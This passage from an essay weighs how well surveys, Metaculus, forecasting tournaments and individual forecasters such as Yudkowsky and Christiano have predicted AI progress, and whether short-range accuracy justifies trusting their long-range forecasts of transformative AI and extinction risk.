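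The surveys' worst misses have since been in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median in the December 2024 survey was about 2054, so the expected date had moved later despite over a year of rapid progress. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution less than two years after that survey. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, coordinated by mathematicians who did not contribute as subject experts. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) credits that result to an Anthropic employee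 working with the company's internal models.

These results also change the assessment of the 2016 survey. Its respondents expected AI to take 50 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and gave it a 10% chance of doing so within ten. It took ten years at most. Alexander judged the survey "just right" in 2023, but he could grade only the forecasts that had come due or come true by then, which excluded this one.

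Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. If they do, even these optimists greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

### Metaculus

Metaculus asks volunteers for probabilities and tracks their scores. Its "Community Prediction" is a median weighted toward recent forecasts. The "Metaculus Prediction" gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result away from 50%, because crowd forecasts tend to be too cautious.

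In 2023, Metaculus disputed critics' claim that its performance on AI questions was "near chance". The critics had calculated a Brier score of 0.237 from some of the site's AI questions. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Metaculus replied that on all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182.

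Its staff also argued that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could get a score like 0.207. If an event's true chance is between 30% and 70%, the best possible forecast has a worse expected score than that. They simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd by treating the average Community Prediction for each of the 64 events as its true probability, then drawing the outcomes at random many times. The simulated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

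The simulation is good evidence against the charge of guessing, but it doesn't show much skill. A calibrated crowd scores around 0.2 only when many of its probabilities are near 50%, which do little to distinguish what will happen from what won't. Saying 50% every time is also an easy baseline to beat. If 30% of the events happened, someone who knew only that base rate would have scored 0.21. Alexander cites a tougher comparison by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who compared Metaculus with a formula that predicts events from how often they have happened before. Metaculus beat the formula on AI questions, but its margin was only about 70% of its margin on all questions.

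The crowd did better when asked for numbers or dates. On 88 such questions, with the range of possible answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the Community Prediction had a CRPS of 0.096, better than the 0.172 that would come from spreading the probability evenly over the range. In the staff's simulations, luck would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. This is stronger evidence than the yes-or-no results, though an even spread is again easy to beat, since it treats absurd values as just as likely as sensible ones.

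In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and offered prize money. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, although this could have been chance.

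Prieto considers whether the results show that AI improves faster than people expect while its effects on the world lag behind, but doubts that some of the questions measured the right things. The computing questions included some about the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

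About 70% of the tournament's final predictions were better than an even spread of probability. The predictions averaged 0.70 on a version of the logarithmic score where an even spread earns zero and higher is better, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's numerical questions. The tournament's average was lower despite the prize money, perhaps because the AI questions were harder or attracted less effort.

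Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive have also changed so much that they can't all have been good, whenever it arrives. The forecast for one of the site's two most popular questions on the subject started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 appeared. Alexander complains that forecasters then added back about 15 years "for approximately no reason", before cutting the estimate even further in 2022.

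### The 2022 tournament

AI researchers may be inexperienced at forecasting, and Metaculus users may know too little about AI, so bringing experts and proven forecasters together might produce better forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they earned rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

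By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
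| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Both did poorly on the Olympiad question, where the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84. Four questions are too few to show that AI experts are generally better at forecasting AI, especially since the questions weren't independent. Someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have missed all four.

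Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The climate questions may help explain why the experts' lead on AI disappeared. The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, but were closer to the truth only on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

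Members of the public did much worse than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Tetlock found something similar about political experts. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have produced very poor forecasts of the four AI results in the table.

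Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Later exercises could start from a visibly faster trend. Around the beginning of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its readers to forecast the year ahead. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Half of them thought that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results:

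| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
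| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were roughly right except on Cybench, though participants' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. The combined forecast for FrontierMath was very accurate, but partly by accident, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast of people who answered before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that o3 had already passed it by the end of 2024. People who answered after the announcement were about 10 points too high.

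Revenue was the biggest surprise, and it doesn't fit the idea that AI's real-world impact always lags behind its test scores. The survey gave participants an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure. It actually grew almost fivefold. Participants also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction to "high", and OpenAI did so. They overestimated how much the American public would worry about AI.

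The survey is also one of the few that tested calibration directly. Participants could add a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and more than a third of those answering most questions did so. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained the outcome, but on revenue only 58% did. We can't learn much from seven questions about whether these people are calibrated in general, since one unexpected result can make many people's ranges wrong at once.

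In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. Its forecasts soon proved too low. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published by the institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, though the test's problems change over time, so scores are hard to compare.

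Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared several of its other forecasts with what happened. Most panelists expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability. AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the total had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd's forecast for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 was 32%, which was higher than most, but the best score had reached 94% by September. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

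The panel was less wrong about mathematics than the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This is an easier target than the survey's because substantial help counts, but the experts still gave only a 10% chance of it happening by 2027.

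Todd blames his own errors on two mistakes that other forecasters may have shared. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, though it is natural to expect 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. Other panelists adjusted as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier.

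Some cautious forecasts were right. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. His own forecast that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

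## Does accuracy on short-range questions show whose long-range AI forecast to trust?

Most of the forecasts scored so far covered only a few years, while the biggest disagreements about AI concern what will happen by 2040 or 2100. Anyone who uses the scores to settle those disagreements is assuming that people who are right about next year's benchmarks are also more likely to be right about the rest of the century.

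There is still a good case for starting with track records. Anyone can look up a dated probability, and the forecaster can't quietly change it later. A persuasive essay may be wrong, but a good score over many questions is hard to fake. Above all, a record is the only way to check a forecaster's confidence without judging their arguments. A reader who can't tell whether an argument for a 99% chance of disaster is sound can still look up how often the forecaster has been wrong when 99% sure.

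Calibration can worsen quickly as forecasts look further ahead. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes a New York Fed analysis of decades of professional economic forecasts, which found that economists were fairly accurate about the near term but overconfident about conditions only a year or two away. They were forecasting the same economy with the same methods, so a change of subject can't explain the difference.

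### Direct evidence

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risks, including human extinction by 2100 from AI or other causes. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Giving more weight to the more accurate participants would therefore hardly change the group's risk estimates.

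This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant, because thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, and luck in the scores pushes any correlation towards zero. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.12. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed it. Many of the questions also had little to do with AI, so someone may have scored well by being right about something like the price of hydrogen.

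Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Participants had four months to persuade one another, but neither group materially changed the other's views. So far, their scores on short-range questions haven't settled the disagreement either.

Epoch AI found that AI Digest survey participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, compared with +0.059 for those who expected it later. Higher is better, but individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a gap this large would arise by chance 39% of the time if the groups were equally good. The survey also had few real sceptics, since 90% of participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040.

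The group with short timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But Epoch AI points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards machines that can do everything. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that such machines are decades away, differ crucially on how well benchmarks measure that progress. If two people give the same forecast for next year's scores, we can't use the result to judge which of them is right about 2040.

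### Dependence and luck

When forecasts do differ, we can measure how strongly an outcome favours one forecaster over another by dividing the probabilities they gave it. On the tournament's four AI outcomes, the domain experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters every time. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 2.3\times 3.5\times 2.2\times 3.7\approx 65.$$

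Someone who started with no preference between the two groups' views of AI progress would now favour the experts' view by 65 to 1, which is about 98% confidence.

The questions weren't independent, though, since faster AI progress would make all four outcomes more likely. In the extreme case, whether AI progress was fast would decide every answer, and the four questions would count as one. The experts gave the outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters gave 9.7%, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1, so the same person would then be only about 72% confident in the experts' view. The right level of confidence is somewhere between 72% and 98%, depending on how dependent the questions were, which nobody knows.

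Even a ratio of 65 to 1 would only show that the experts had a better view than the superforecasters of how quickly AI would improve between 2022 and 2025. It wouldn't show that their view was good, since a forecaster who had given each outcome an 80% chance would beat the experts by about 200 to 1, again assuming independence. It also wouldn't show that the experts are right about extinction, which depends on whether people can control advanced AI as well as on how quickly it improves.

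Dependence makes it harder to collect enough evidence. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes around 100 unique questions to tell forecasters apart reliably. If the errors on $n$ questions have an average correlation of $\rho$, the questions are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred questions are worth about nine. A thousand are worth about ten, so adding more questions of the same kind barely helps.

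Choosing the person with the best record can also mean choosing someone who was lucky. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin flips, we should expect one of them to get all ten right, but that person's next guess will be no better than anyone else's. If one flip decided all ten answers and each person stuck to heads or tails, about 512 people would have perfect records. AI forecasting is somewhere between these cases. After several years of fast progress, many people who always expect fast progress will have excellent records, whatever their reasons. We can guard against this by choosing forecasters first and then scoring them on new questions, as the Good Judgment Project did with its superforecasters. But if progress is still fast, the same people will also do well on new AI questions.

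### How much should anyone defer to Yudkowsky?

Arguments about track records in AI often become arguments about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2022 publicly expressed near-certainty that AI would kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't give this estimate more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel put the risk this century in the low-to-mid single digits, in percentage terms.

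Garfinkel's clearest examples are old. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel's next example is a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers achieving a sudden breakthrough with "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which have since been central to AI progress, but he also praised Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand that now looks like a dead end.

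Garfinkel called these examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He later conceded that he hadn't adequately defended his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, and that he might drop his example about the use of utility theory in arguments for AI risk. He still maintained that Yudkowsky is biased towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He answered the objection that anyone's youthful writing contains mistakes by saying that few young people decide a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and found an organization to prevent it. The nanotechnology prediction closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one about AI, so it seems more relevant than an ordinary youthful error.

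Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that anyone who breaks new ground should be expected to have a mixed record, and that cautious people may look better only because they never made big claims that could fail. Ngo thought readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his general view of AI a lot of weight, because he identified important arguments before almost anyone else. Garfinkel replied that the first person to take a neglected theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may have taken it up early because they were too confident.

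Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, argued that even when everyone agrees to take the risk of doom from AI seriously, its exact probability matters for allocating money. He guessed that Yudkowsky's probability was about 99.99%. If the probability is that high, work to prevent catastrophic pandemics matters in only one in 10,000 possible futures, because AI kills everyone in the others. If it is below 50%, the same work loses less than half its value.

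Ngo answered that nobody should adopt the 99.99% literally. He considered an organization that would be valuable mainly if a few of Yudkowsky's key claims were true. Suppose Yudkowsky gives those claims 90% and everyone else gives them 10%. Ngo halved Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and gave it 30% of the weight:

$$0.3\times 0.45+0.7\times 0.10\approx 0.20.$$

Listening to Yudkowsky in this way doubles the organization's estimated value, which is a small change compared with Shah's factor of 10,000.

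Ngo's approach is sensible if we know how large a correction to make. But halving 99.99% still leaves about 50%, at least ten times Garfinkel's estimate, and we can't tell from Yudkowsky's record whether to divide by two or by twenty. To work that out, we would need many of his past probabilities and their outcomes. Garfinkel's examples are a handful of mostly unquantified claims, which give us reason to distrust Yudkowsky's near-certainty but not enough information to choose another probability. Ngo's point about originality is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, which Garfinkel also recommends.

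### The Olympiad disagreement

The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano over the Mathematical Olympiad is more useful because both gave numbers and agreed beforehand what they would be worth. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of AI winning gold by 2025 at 8% and treated Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" as exactly 16%. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit, and if it didn't, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit:

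$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1,\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx 0.13.$$

AI won gold, and Christiano confirmed that the question had resolved in Yudkowsky's favour. One bit is a factor of two, so someone who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano originally recommended an update of this size, but after a commenter called it far too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05, he agreed that it would be reasonable not to change much. Neither man had thought about the question for long.

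Christiano had also explained why the result would be weak evidence about their deeper disagreement. He was relying on intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so the question barely tested his belief that AI improves smoothly in areas where many people compete. Another commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. If so, the gold medal also supports the forecasts of many people who don't share Yudkowsky's views about extinction.

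Yudkowsky and Christiano had tried to find a better test. Yudkowsky suggested that the world economy was more likely to double within some four-year period before the world ended on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, so Yudkowsky would be paid only just before the money became useless. This is a general problem with using bets to compare forecasts of extinction.

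### From technical trends to politics

People who extrapolated technical trends have earned some credit. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate recent forecasts. The scenario put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, which many readers would have considered wild. Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the credit successful forecasters have earned shouldn't extend to everything else about AI. They had an advantage because they took straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the implications sounded like science fiction. But politics, geopolitics and culture will increasingly determine what happens, and no such graph shows whether the United States and China will negotiate or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash.

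Nardo finds that the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" mostly came true and the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. For example, Kokotajlo now thinks he was probably wrong that AI would shift people's political views. *AI 2027* shows a similar pattern. It predicted that China would centralize its AI labs and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

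Two scenarios with overlapping authors are a small sample, and revenue doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since it is an economic outcome that *AI 2027* underestimated. Nardo also observes that Kokotajlo wrote a single detailed story in 2021, whereas *AI 2027* came with wide ranges of dates despite having a whole team and a shorter horizon. Nardo takes this as a sign that the future has become harder to predict, but it could also mean that the authors have become more careful about stating their uncertainty.

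The basic argument still seems right, and it applies even to forecasts that look purely technical. The *AI 2027* forecasters' current dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Their record gives some reason to trust their view of what would happen without a slowdown, but much less reason to trust them, or anyone with a similar record, on whether governments will impose one.

### Partial remedies

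Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term events that stand in for long-run outcomes are hard to find. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) likewise warns that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Several methods can provide some evidence before 2100.

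One approach is to score intermediate indicators. The next group of the 2022 tournament's questions resolves in 2030, which will show whether the people who did well over three years also do well over eight. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1, though many people would probably treat it as a victory for the sceptics.

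Conditional questions ask how a forecaster's long-range view would change if some earlier event happened. Christiano answered two of these before the Olympiad result. He said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. Answers like these let us check whether someone's beliefs are consistent without waiting until 2040. Since Christiano gave gold an 8% chance, his probability of transformative AI without a gold medal, $x$, had to satisfy

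$$0.08\times 0.40+0.92\,x=0.25,$$

which gives about 23.7%. A forecaster who would raise their estimate a lot after gold and leave it unchanged otherwise is being inconsistent. But consistency isn't accuracy, and a conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never occurs.

A third method scores people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, which gives a result immediately, even for a question about 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives three reasons to prefer superforecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk to those of domain experts. People with lower estimates scored better by this method, people with high estimates showed signs of a pessimistic bias, and track records favour superforecasters, though the paper calls this last evidence "scant". In one example, superforecasters were better than academics at estimating ranges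 for the effects of development programmes several years ahead.

Scoring people on how well they predict others' answers may show who understands both sides of an argument, but it can't detect an error that everyone shares. Before AI won Olympiad gold, someone could have scored very well by knowing that most forecasters thought it unlikely. The preference for superforecasters also predates the tournament's AI results, and the experts did better than the superforecasters on those questions.

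AI systems may make some of these methods cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test of mostly short-range questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone. More recently, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes an AI forecasting system, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest in August. But matching skilled humans on short-range questions doesn't show that a system's long-range forecasts can be trusted. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that both human and AI superforecasters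 have underestimated AI progress every year, and that this summer they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he describes paying $8 for an AI forecast about the common cold in 2040, which he could check only by comparing it with another forecaster's answer. The main advantage of AI systems may be that they can answer thousands of linked conditional questions, which would exhaust a human panel. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.
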